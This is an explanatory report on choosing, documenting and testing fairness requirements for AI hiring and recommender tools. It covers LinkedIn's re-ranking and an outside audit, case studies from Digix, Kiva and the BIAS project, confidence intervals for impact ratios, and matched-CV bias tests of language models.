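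When AI allocates something scarce, such as places in a recruiter's search results, equal treatment means a form of predictive parity, in which people with the same score should have equally good outcomes regardless of group. When nothing scarce is being allocated, such as when members look at job recommendations, the system has to meet a minimum standard of quality for every group.

Suppose a recruiter's search returns 80 men and 20 women, and 20% of the qualified people are women. Equal treatment allows this list. Under the product equity strategy, the system might then show the recruiter a message that women are underrepresented and suggest broader search terms.

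None of the three options for the 200 applicants would satisfy this default if the tool gave only a yes or no. Under X, 87% of the people shortlisted from A are qualified, compared with 69% of those from B. Y and Z have wider gaps, at least in their best cases.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that predictive parity can preserve the status quo. If members of a group rarely used the site in the past, the system may give them low scores, so few people see them and the data about them never improve. They suggest reserving a share of sessions, say 5%, for showing people who might be qualified but about whom the system has too little data.

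Their case study concerns "People Also Viewed", which suggests more profiles to someone viewing one. The model's scores were too low for women, who formed more connections than men with the same score. The team looked for the cause and tried methods that didn't use gender when scoring people. The best of these in its main comparison reduced the gap only from 13.3% to 10.7%. Adjusting the scores by gender removed the gap in offline tests.

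Before launch, the team checked whether showing women more often would expose them to more unwanted contact. In a live experiment, women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and reported problems about as often as before. A US employer could not safely copy the adjustment in a hiring tool, but it could follow the same order of steps, using gender only as a last resort.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues present the default as LinkedIn's own decision. They promise to use feedback from members, customers and advocacy groups, but don't describe any of these groups taking part in this decision. The published record covers the default well, including the reasons for it, its known weakness and the alternatives that failed. It covers the equity strategy, which involves the more contested choices, in much less detail.

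### A French company that left out gender

*Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction* (Coron and Porcher, 2026) follows two algorithms at a French telecommunications company with about 90,000 employees, which the paper calls Digix. One recommended training courses to employees. The other screened CVs; the company received more than 100,000 a year. One of the researchers worked there as a project manager in 2016 and 2017 without telling colleagues about the research. The job gave the researchers access to more than 230 internal documents, though they formally interviewed only two data scientists.

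The data scientists wanted as much data as possible, including gender, to detect and correct bias. The legal experts wanted to exclude gender to prevent direct discrimination. HR staff and the legal experts made the decision and excluded gender.

A company that keeps no data on gender has in effect chosen fairness through unawareness, under which a tool may not use sensitive attributes. That choice is hard to revisit, because without data on gender nobody can test the tool for gaps between men and women. The company could instead keep gender out of the model but store it separately for testing, with strict limits on access.

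Digix judged the screening tool by how well it agreed with recruiters. For each advertisement, the data scientists compared the tool's top 20 CVs with the recruiter's, and one of them reported an 84% match. The tool dropped one or two of every ten CVs the recruiter kept. The data scientist called this "socially acceptable", but the applicants affected had no say in that judgment.

Applicants did not take part in the design, and Digix did not tell them about the tool. The company explained the training algorithm to its employees and the screening algorithm to its recruiters. The data scientist said that with applicants, "the only issue was to ensure non-discrimination in the event of an appeal".

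The legal team kept a file on the training algorithm. The part that Coron and Porcher quote gives the project's purpose and the categories of data. Such a list shows what went into the model, but not that the data scientists disagreed about gender, or why.

### Kiva's competing ideas of fairness

Kiva is a US nonprofit through which people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Its recommender helps lenders choose among loan requests. Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023), in *The Many Faces of Fairness*, interviewed 23 employees and found four ideas of fairness at work:

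- **Consequences.** Recommend the loans that do the most good or carry the least risk.
- **Equal opportunity.** Help the people whom other sources of finance exclude.
- **Character.** Let lenders judge who deserves a loan.
- **Duty.** Follow the rules that Kiva owes to everyone involved.

Smith's dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), describes how definitions of fairness conflict in lending. Many of the loans that help borrowers most are also the riskiest, so recommending them may cost lenders money. A lender who isn't repaid has less to lend to the next borrower.

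Even employees who agree on equal opportunity can disagree about whom to help. Women have less access to finance than men worldwide, but on Kiva they have received about 80% of loans and are more likely than men to get funding. A recommender that promotes women's loans therefore reduces the worldwide inequality but increases the one on Kiva. A team has to decide which population it wants to be fair to before it chooses between definitions.

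Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, later held workshops with nine employees from five departments. One participant suggested rotating loans so that each gets a good position for a while, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders what is fair, and would instead give them filters to choose for themselves.

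Participants in each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were how many lenders Kiva attracts and keeps, and how often loans that are about to expire or nearly funded get the rest of their money. But participants could not combine the indicators into an overall judgement, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One participant proposed giving each indicator a starting weight and adjusting it by experiment. Experiments can show how a change of weights affects borrowers and lenders, but somebody still has to decide which result is better.

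Borrowers and lenders did not attend the workshops. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and reaching borrowers in dozens of countries would have been practically and ethically difficult, so employees spoke for both groups. The workshops produced a list of indicators for a planned dashboard, along with questions about who is responsible for changes and when to reassess them. The workshops did not settle which idea of fairness should prevail, and Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues did not expect them to. The researchers see the indicators as a way for people who disagree to discuss the same facts.

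### Keeping disagreement visible in the BIAS project

BIAS is an EU research project on AI in hiring. It has nine partner institutions and was due to run from November 2022 to October 2026, according to BFH's *BIAS*. Puttick, Rigotti and colleagues (2025) describe its prototype in *Shifting Paradigms*. For each new applicant, the tool finds the ten or so most similar past applicants and combines the decisions that recruiters made about them. The researchers don't think suitability for a job can be measured on a single scale, so the tool sorts applicants into "Shortlist", "Longlist" or "Negative" instead of ranking them. If the past cases are not very similar, it can flag the applicant for closer review.

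The similarity of two applicants is a weighted sum:

*S*(*X*, *Y*) = Σ *wᵢ* *sᵢ*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

Here *X* and *Y* are two applicants, *sᵢ* is how alike they are on attribute *i*, such as education, and *wᵢ* is how much that attribute matters. The starting weights come from ratings by HR staff at the project's industry partner. Some attributes the staff rated highly, including the university's name and the applicant's district, could act as proxies for ethnicity or class. Puttick and colleagues acknowledge both this danger and the possibility that past hiring decisions were unfair.

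For the longer term, they propose "agonistic" tools. Agonistic decision-making lets opponents keep arguing instead of requiring them to reach a consensus. Such a tool would present applicants under several criteria and several ways of balancing values. For the 200 applicants, a recruiter might see lists X, Y and Z side by side, with a mark next to everyone who appears on only some of them.

Puttick and colleagues describe this as an ideal and have not built it. It would at least show recruiters that a shortlist depends on a choice. But the employer has to interview somebody, so a recruiter still has to settle the disagreement by picking a list. Unless recruiters must choose before seeing the names and give a reason, they could pick whichever list includes a favourite candidate.

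They also suggest limiting the choice to the Pareto front, the set of options that can't improve on one goal without getting worse on another. That removes options that are worse all round, but X, Y and Z would all remain. It may help more to heed their warning that designers who think in trade-offs tend to overlook solutions that serve both values. A team should therefore look for a fourth option, such as a more accurate test, before choosing among the three.

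BIAS planned to consult far more people than the other three organisations. CORDIS's *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market* lists workshops for at least 490 participants, including workers and applicants, and a survey of at least 4,000 workers. But only HR staff took part in the survey that set the prototype's starting weights. The project recorded what different groups meant by fairness, how HR staff rated each attribute and the prototype's flaws. Critics can use that record to question a particular weight, such as the one for district.

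### Whether the paying customer wins

A sceptic could say that this consultation is for show, and that reconciling definitions of fairness means giving paying customers what they want. Some evidence supports this. LinkedIn pursues equity goals "in partnership with customers who choose to pursue equity goals", so employers who don't care about them can presumably carry on as before. At Kiva, one of the most popular fairness indicators measures whether lenders return. Employees argued that this also helps borrowers, which is true as long as returning lenders don't keep choosing the same kinds of borrower. One employee quoted by Smith said that Kiva had found limits to how far it could push lenders.

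At Jobindex, only one of the 40 people Kaya and Bogers interviewed defined fairness as involving more than one party. This person, a recruiter, mentioned candidates and "the companies who are buying the product".

Business considerations may influence the choice of fairness measure even when customers don't ask for a particular one. In another study in her dissertation, Smith interviewed 15 machine-learning practitioners at Spotify about choosing fairness measures. One chose a utility-based measure as the "easiest path", partly because product managers would be more likely to accept it. Participants were uncomfortable making such decisions alone, and some wanted a fairness expert or business leaders to join them.

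Other evidence points the other way. HR was the internal customer at Digix, and it accepted less data and simpler algorithms to reduce legal risk and make the tools easier to explain. Kiva has a page section that promotes loans unlikely to be fully funded, which lenders left to themselves would tend to pass over. LinkedIn's framework tells engineers to remove any feature they can't justify, even if the model becomes less accurate. (The correction to "People Also Viewed" doesn't count for either side, because it also increased activity on profiles by 2%, so LinkedIn gave up nothing.)

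Paying customers therefore don't always get their way, but in these cases organisations listened most to people who could leave or sue. Lenders can take their money elsewhere, and employers can buy another tool. Digix's fear that applicants might bring a complaint did more to shape its tool than any concern for their views. Consultation alone is unlikely to protect applicants, so a team also needs requirements that it can't drop when a customer objects.

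A team can check itself by reviewing its last ten decisions and noting who bore the burden of each. If it was never the employer, the sceptic is probably right about that team. In the example, Y requires eight more interviews than X, which adds six hours at 45 minutes each. An employer may decide that six hours is too much for up to five more qualified people, but it should have to record that decision in writing.

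### What a decision record should contain

A good record lets someone who was not there understand the decision and argue against it. The table shows invented entries for a team that chose Y.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | X, Y and Z, with the best and worst figures for each; a more accurate test, which the vendor can't supply until next year |
| Meaning of "qualified" | Two assessors who did not know the applicant's group both gave a rating of 4 or 5 |
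| Rule | Comply with the law; find at least 75% of the qualified people in each group; then find as many as 85 interviews allow. The team agreed on this before it had the figures |
| Legal check | A lawyer confirmed that the change applies to everyone and that the job doesn't need the dropped criterion |
| Who decided | The head of recruitment, by name |
| Who was consulted | Eight recruiters, eight rejected applicants and two members of the works council |
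| Who was absent | People who gave up during the application; the team emailed 60 and none replied |
| Objections | A recruiter: "We'll spend the extra interviews on people we'd never hire" |
| Who bears the cost | The employer, through eight more interviews; applicants from A, through more competition |
| Expected result | Of the first 80 extra people interviewed, at least 20 are qualified |
| Review | In six months, or earlier if a listed event occurs; the head of audit decides whether one has |

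Reviewers most need to see the objections and the absent groups, but teams leave these out most often because they make the decision look weaker. If the recruiter's prediction comes true, the team will know that somebody foresaw the problem and can ask what else that person expects. Quoting objections in the speaker's own words prevents the winning side from rewriting them.

The best and worst figures matter because the best case is easy to mistake for a forecast. A manager who approved Y expecting it to find 65 qualified people might abandon it when it finds 62, even though X would find fewer.

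### When to reopen a decision

The team can decide whether to reopen the decision by comparing the actual result with the expected one, rather than by how people feel at the time. The 80 extra interviews would come from ten vacancies like the one in the example. If Y's extra people were chosen at random from the 71 applicants in B whom X rejects, about 6 of the 80 would be qualified. In the best case, 50 would be. Fewer than 20 would suggest that the employer is paying for many interviews to find few qualified people, and that the recruiter had a point.

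Some events should reopen a decision whatever the results:

- **The label turns out to be wrong.** X may then no longer have equal detection rates, and the comparison between the options changes.
- **The vendor replaces the model, or the employer uses the tool for a different job.** The old figures may no longer apply.
- **The law changes.** The team may have to add or remove an option.
- **An absent group becomes reachable.** Its members may raise a harm that none of the measures covers.

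A scheduled review is still necessary, because slow changes in the applicant pool may not trigger any of these. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues also recommend that teams periodically re-evaluate their corrections. Someone other than the original decision-maker should decide whether to reopen the decision, because people tend to be reluctant to look for evidence that they were wrong.

Disliking one shortlist is a bad reason to reopen the choice of fairness definition. Changing the rules after seeing who did well can itself be discrimination, as New Haven found when it threw out the results of its firefighters' exam. Unless the current process turns out to be unlawful, the team should fill the vacancy under the existing rule and apply any new rule to the next vacancy.

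## Building the requirements in and testing them

The team that chose Option Y has a written rule that the tool must find at least 75% of the qualified people in each group. The team still has to decide which part of the system to change and how to check that the change worked.

### Where a requirement can enter the system

The table lists six places where a team could intervene, with an invented change for each.

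| Place | A change that could help | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Assessors re-rate old applications that recruiters may have underrated | The lack of records on people who never applied |
| Training objective | Training penalises the model for missing more qualified people in one group than in another | Gaps between groups that the objective doesn't name |
| Decision threshold | The cutoff falls from 60 points to 55 for everyone | The order of the applicants |
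| Re-ranking | Software reorders the finished list so that each group gets its share of the top places | The absence of people the search never found |
| Interface | The recruiter sees 25 names at once, without scores | Preferences the recruiter already has |
| Procedure | The recruiter opens every application on the page before rejecting anyone | The neglect of good applicants on later pages |

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites research that traces disparities to training data, the choice of features, the ranking objective, the system's settings and how people use its output. A team should therefore look for the cause before it picks a remedy. If a tool misses qualified women because it counts a childcare break as missing experience, dropping that rule helps every parent with the same gap, while re-ranking the results would move some women up the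 list but leave the rule in place.

The cause may also be a biased label. Fabris and colleagues point out that even job tenure, which screening models often predict, depends partly on managers' evaluations and dismissals.

Late changes have practical advantages, however. Geyik and colleagues chose re-ranking at LinkedIn because it works with any model and can run as a separate component. It can also run after business rules that alter the list, such as one that removes the recruiter's own colleagues. They describe it as a "fail-safe" that complements work on the data and training.

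### LinkedIn's re-ranking method

LinkedIn tested its re-ranker in 2018 in Talent Search, the product recruiters use to look for candidates. The method has three steps:

1. The system counts the men and women who match the recruiter's search, using inferred gender. It treats everyone who matches as qualified, and their proportions become the target.
2. For each rank *k* and each group with target share *p*, the system sets limits on how many of the top *k* may come from that group: ⌊*pk*⌋ ≤ count ≤ ⌈*pk*⌉. The minimum is *pk* rounded down and the maximum is *pk* rounded up.
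3. The system fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's best-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, the place goes to the best-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

Suppose 40% of the people who match a search are women, but only two of the ten highest scorers are women. The skew is ln(0.2 / 0.4) = −0.69. The minimum and maximum number of women in the top ten are both 4, because 0.4 × 10 is a whole number. The table shows the result with invented scores.

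| Rank | Women allowed so far | By score alone | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0–1 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | 1–2 | Man, 0.92 | **Woman, 0.90** |
| 4 | 1–2 | **Woman, 0.90** | Man, 0.92 |
| 5 | 2 | Man, 0.89 | **Woman, 0.85** |
| 6 | 2–3 | Man, 0.88 | Man, 0.89 |
| 7 | 2–3 | Man, 0.87 | Man, 0.88 |
| 8 | 3–4 | Man, 0.86 | **Woman, 0.82** |
| 9 | 3–4 | **Woman, 0.85** | Man, 0.87 |
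| 10 | 4 | Man, 0.84 | **Woman, 0.80** |

At rank 3 the minimum rises to one and the list has no women yet, so the woman with 0.90 goes ahead of the man with 0.92. The minimum also determines the choice at ranks 5, 8 and 10. The skew is now zero, and two men have moved from eighth and tenth place to eleventh and twelfth.

The man with 0.86 could object that a woman with 0.80 is ranked above him. His objection is reasonable if the scores are accurate, but much less so if the model underrates women, and re-ranking can't show which is true. The method also uses gender to rank individuals, so in the US it carries much the same legal risk as separate cutoffs. It protects only candidates, not companies or recruiters.

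A flawed search makes the target unreliable. If the search missed half of the women, they would make up 25% of the pool instead of 40%, and the minimum number of women required in the top ten would fall to two.

In the 2018 test, LinkedIn gave the re-ranked lists to half of several hundred thousand recruiters for three weeks. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The average skew of the worse-off gender in the top 100 went from −0.259 to −0.011, which is equivalent to going from about 77% of its target share to 99%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the method to all Recruiter users.

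The improvement in skew is expected, since the software enforces a target. The messages are better evidence because they suggest that recruiters found the new lists about as useful as the old ones. But Geyik and colleagues did not report whether women received more of those messages or more jobs.

### An outside audit of LinkedIn in 2025

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) tested the product without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 different searches from New York and collected rankings of about 26,000 people, repeating many of the searches over five days. They inferred gender mainly from first names. For 5,700 profiles they also judged gender themselves from full names and any photos, and the two methods agreed 95% of the time.

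In nearly every search with a full list available, women had less than their share of the first 25 places, though the gap had mostly closed by rank 100. Across a larger set of searches, the average skew of the worse-off gender was −0.36 in the top 25 and −0.21 in the top 100, far from the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported.

This measure can never be positive because it uses whichever gender is further below its target. Even a random list of 25 would average about −0.2 if 30% of the pool were women. The audit is therefore good evidence that the visible lists did not stay within the 2019 limits, but the averages are weaker evidence of whether the ranking favoured men than the direction of the gap is. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, women were consistently the worse-off group near the top, though men were behind in some broader searches, such as those for human resources managers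 and interior designers.

Behzad and colleagues also repeated searches on a later day and measured how many people had dropped out of the top places. In the top 25 and top 50, women's dropout rate was about 7 percentage points higher than men's, so a recruiter who returned the next day would have been less likely to find the same women than the same men. The auditors could not tell whether these women had found jobs or the ranking had changed.

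The audit has several limits. The auditors used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that shows only people within three steps of the account holder's network. They wrote the searches themselves, from official job titles and real job advertisements, and did not click on profiles as a recruiter would. Their race labels were too unreliable for firm conclusions. LinkedIn may also have changed its aim, since its 2023 default does not require representative lists. The auditors never saw the messages meant to alert recruiters to underrepresentation.

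### Acceptance tests and small numbers

An acceptance test is a test a system must pass before its owner releases it or a buyer accepts it. *Responsible AI* (2026), a page from the hiring software vendor Eightfold, lists a "pass" for disparate impact, governance and risk assessment from an independent audit under New York City's law. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a buyer should ask which threshold the auditor applied and how many people were in each group.

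Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 5 of 20 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 25%, and the impact ratio is 0.83. Selecting one more person from the smaller group would raise the ratio to 1.00, and selecting one fewer would lower it to 0.67.

A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty the sample leaves. If the tool selects *a* of *m* people in one group and *b* of *n* in the other, an approximate 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by *e*^(1.96*s*) to the ratio multiplied by it, where

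*s* = √(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*)

| Applicants in each group | Selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 20 | 30 and 5 | 0.83 | 0.37 to 1.88 |
| 1,000 and 200 | 300 and 50 | 0.83 | 0.64 to 1.08 |
| 10,000 and 2,000 | 3,000 and 500 | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| 40,000 and 8,000 | 12,000 and 2,000 | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.87 |

The formula is rough for counts as small as five. With 120 applicants, the data are consistent with both a tool that strongly disadvantages the small group and one that strongly favours it. It takes about 48,000 applicants to show with 95% confidence that a ratio of 0.83 is above 0.8.

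If the test uses only the ratio, one person can decide the result, but if it requires the whole interval to lie above 0.8, almost every small employer will fail, including fair ones. It is better to allow three results. The tool passes if the whole interval lies above 0.8, fails if it lies below, and is undecided if the interval includes 0.8. If the result is undecided, the team checks the criteria by hand and collects more data until a fixed date. Combining vacancies narrows the interval, but the team should still look at each type of job separately.

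The team also has to limit the number of test attempts. A tool that fails nine times out of ten has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five independent tests. A vendor who reports only the passing result has not shown that the tool is fair, so the contract should require the vendor to report every result.

### Missing data and overlapping groups

Many teams don't know their applicants' race or gender. According to Behzad and colleagues, only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in its survey. Auditors often infer race or ethnicity from names, but wrong guesses put people in the wrong group and make real gaps between groups look smaller.

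Suppose a tool selects 30% of group A and 20% of an equally large group B, a ratio of 0.67. If the auditor labels 72% of each group correctly and the errors are unrelated to selection, the people labelled A have a selection rate of 0.72 × 30% + 0.28 × 20% = 27.2%. The rate for those labelled B is 22.8%, so the measured ratio is 0.84. The tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule only because the labels are poor. With 95% accuracy, the measured ratio would be 0.69, close to the true 0.67. In the LinkedIn audit, the race labels agreed with the auditors' own judgement 72% of the time.

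It is better to ask applicants for their demographic information and let them decline. The team should then report the selection rate of those who decline. If that rate is 10% and everyone else's is 30%, a good ratio of selection rates between the groups who answered leaves out the applicants who did worst.

Overlapping groups, such as older Black women, are smaller still. Two genders, six ethnic groups and two age bands produce 24 combinations, so 1,000 applicants average about 42 per combination. If the team tests all 24 at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 71%, assuming the tests are independent. A stricter level of 0.05 / 24, or about 0.2%, reduces that chance but makes the team more likely to miss real gaps. A reasonable compromise is to choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints or the history of the job, and treat gaps in any others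 as leads to investigate.

LinkedIn's re-ranker can also miss its minimums when there are many groups. Geyik and colleagues prove that the deployed version always meets them for up to three groups, but with four or more, two groups can become entitled to the same place. They describe another version that avoids this. Neither version solves the rounding problem, since a group with 4% of the pool has a minimum of zero until rank 25.

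### Tests with matched CVs

A team can get a larger sample by creating fictitious applicants. In a matched-CV test, an audit study of the tool itself, the tester submits two CVs that differ only in a cue such as the name. The method also works for recommenders. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, used matched male and female profiles on China's four largest job boards and found that jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and asked for 0.9% less experience.

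Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, show how to analyse such a test. They gave language models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except that one candidate had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave the same answer for both candidates in most pairs. It invited only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total.

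McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different answers. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of such pairs in each direction, then

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here the result is about 186, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job posting, so the pairs were not fully independent. To allow for this, they drew 2,000 new samples of whole postings from their data and recalculated the gap each time, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points.

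A small test could easily miss a gap of this size. With 500 pairs, a team might expect about 20 to differ in one direction and 9 in the other. That gives a χ² of 3.4, which is not significant.

If a tool always gives the same answer to the same CV, the team can require that changing the name never changes the result. But a language model may give different answers to identical requests, so the tester should submit some CVs twice, unchanged, to see how much the answers vary by chance.

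### How language models screen CVs

Gao and colleagues found a different pattern in newer models. None of the 13 models they tested that were released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of these results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men over women. Most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and the rest showed no significant gender gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal is explained by changes in post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour. They consider a gap in either direction unfair.

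In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment. All five models gave the male versions higher average salary estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Some of the models were old, including GPT-3.5.

The male and female versions also differed in wording, for example "technical" against "understanding". In a smaller experiment with 300 CVs and four models, Keita and colleagues separated the effect of wording from that of name, title and pronouns. The models gave higher estimates for the male-coded wording whether they played a regular recruiter or a senior HR expert. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three models playing the recruiter, but in only one playing the expert. A team that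 changes only names would therefore miss the effect of wording.

The two studies can both be right, because a model could invite women more often and still suggest lower pay for them. So a team has to test every output it plans to use, with its own prompts and realistic job information. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. The gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and favoured Black and female candidates.

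Age may be the larger problem. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten openly available models choose between two job applicants, both before and after post-training. Post-training made the models better at choosing by skills and experience, but also 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. An employer that tested only for race and sex bias, as New York City requires, would miss this.

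Bone and colleagues also measured how often every model rejected the same applicant. This share rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age. If ten models had each rejected applicants at random half the time, all ten would have rejected about one applicant in 1,000. Some agreement is reasonable, because several models can correctly reject the same weak application. But if employers use different models with the same bias, they may all reject the same applicant, and no employer can detect that by testing its own tool.

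These results are a poor guide to any particular product, because the newest model Gao and colleagues tested dates from April 2026 and a vendor may have changed its model or prompt since its last test. The results do show that a team can't assume which group a model will favour and should rerun the test after every change of model.

### Reviewers who follow the tool

A human reviewer protects applicants from a biased tool only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with it. Behzad and colleagues, citing research on web search by Joachims and colleagues, say that people tend to engage with results near the top and trust that they are the best. Recruiters may well do the same, but choosing a colleague has higher stakes than choosing a web page, so a team should measure how its own reviewers behave.

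Suppose a tool recommends 50% of group A and 30% of group B, while reviewers working alone would invite 40% of each. If the reviewers follow the tool in 80% of cases and otherwise decide for themselves, they will invite 48% of A (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40%) and 32% of B. The ratio of B's rate to A's rises only from 0.60 to 0.67, even though the reviewers have no bias of their own.

To measure this influence, a team can take 200 old applications and mark each one "recommended" for one reviewer and "not recommended" for another, choosing at random who sees which. If reviewers invite 60% of the applications when labeled "recommended" and 35% of the same applications when labeled "not recommended", the label has changed the invitation rate by 25 percentage points. The team should tell reviewers beforehand that some labels in the exercise will be artificial, and should not use the results in real decisions.

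If the tool's score strongly influences reviewers, it is more important that they read each application before seeing the score. This helps only if they are allowed to disagree with the score without having to justify it to a manager every time.

### Where fairness work drops out

A test is useful only if someone runs it in time. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who built recommenders at seven large technology companies. At the start of a project, the legal team told the developers which data they could not use, and the developers guessed where unfairness might arise. They then built the model and looked for unexpected results in old data. The company's fairness team usually joined only when the model was already being tested with real users.

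By then, changes were hard to make. Most of the builders could decide whether to act on the fairness team's advice. One said they would normally just remove a single feature if asked, but anything requiring a lot of work needed "another broader discussion". Some of the advice concerned designs the builders had already replaced.

All 11 spent 10% of their time or less on fairness. They put keeping the system running first because an outage, unlike an unfair ranking, was an emergency. They wrote more than five new fairness measures in a typical project, but about half of the 11 had trouble reusing earlier measures because nobody had documented their purpose.

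Participants said that the legal team, by contrast, gave early, definite advice, and one said that it gave reasons when it said no. A fairness requirement could work in much the same way if it has a threshold, an owner and a stated purpose, and is written before anyone builds the model. Yan and colleagues caution, however, that fairness may never fit rules as rigid as legal ones.

The interviews took place in 2022, only at very large companies, and included nobody from the legal or fairness teams. They show that these problems occur but not how common they are. A team can easily check its own practice by looking up when it first ran a fairness test in its last project. If users had already started to see the system's results, the test came too late to protect them.

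### Failures and their signs

A system can fail a fairness requirement even when the metric for it looks good. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.67. The employer then adds a long form, and 40 women who would not have been selected give up before the tool screens them. The tool now selects 20 of 60 women, or 33%, and the ratio rises to 1.11, although no more women get interviews. The team would notice this only if it tracked the number of people as well as the rate.

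The table lists this failure and others that a team should look for after release.

| Failure | Sign | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The metric improves but people's experience does not | Complaints continue at the same rate or concern the same problem | Whether the measure covers what people complain about, and the ranks that recruiters actually read |
| Shrinking the pool meets the threshold | The ratio rises, but the number of people selected from the group does not | How many people start, finish and abandon the application at each step |
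| The search lowers its own target | The list matches the pool, but the pool has fewer women than the occupation does | A sample of qualified people whom the search missed |
| Someone repeats the test until the tool passes | The report gives one result and no number of attempts | The dates and results of all tests |
| Poor labels hide a gap | The gap grows when the team uses applicants' own answers instead of guesses from names | The accuracy of the labels for each group |
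| The test covers an old version | The model or prompt is newer than the report | The version number, and whether anyone repeated the test |
| Reviewers copy the tool | Reviewers' decisions change when the tester swaps the recommendation | How reviewers judge the same files without a recommendation |
| Nobody owns the requirement after release | An alert stays open for weeks, or the named owner has left | Who can stop the tool today, and when that person last looked at the results |
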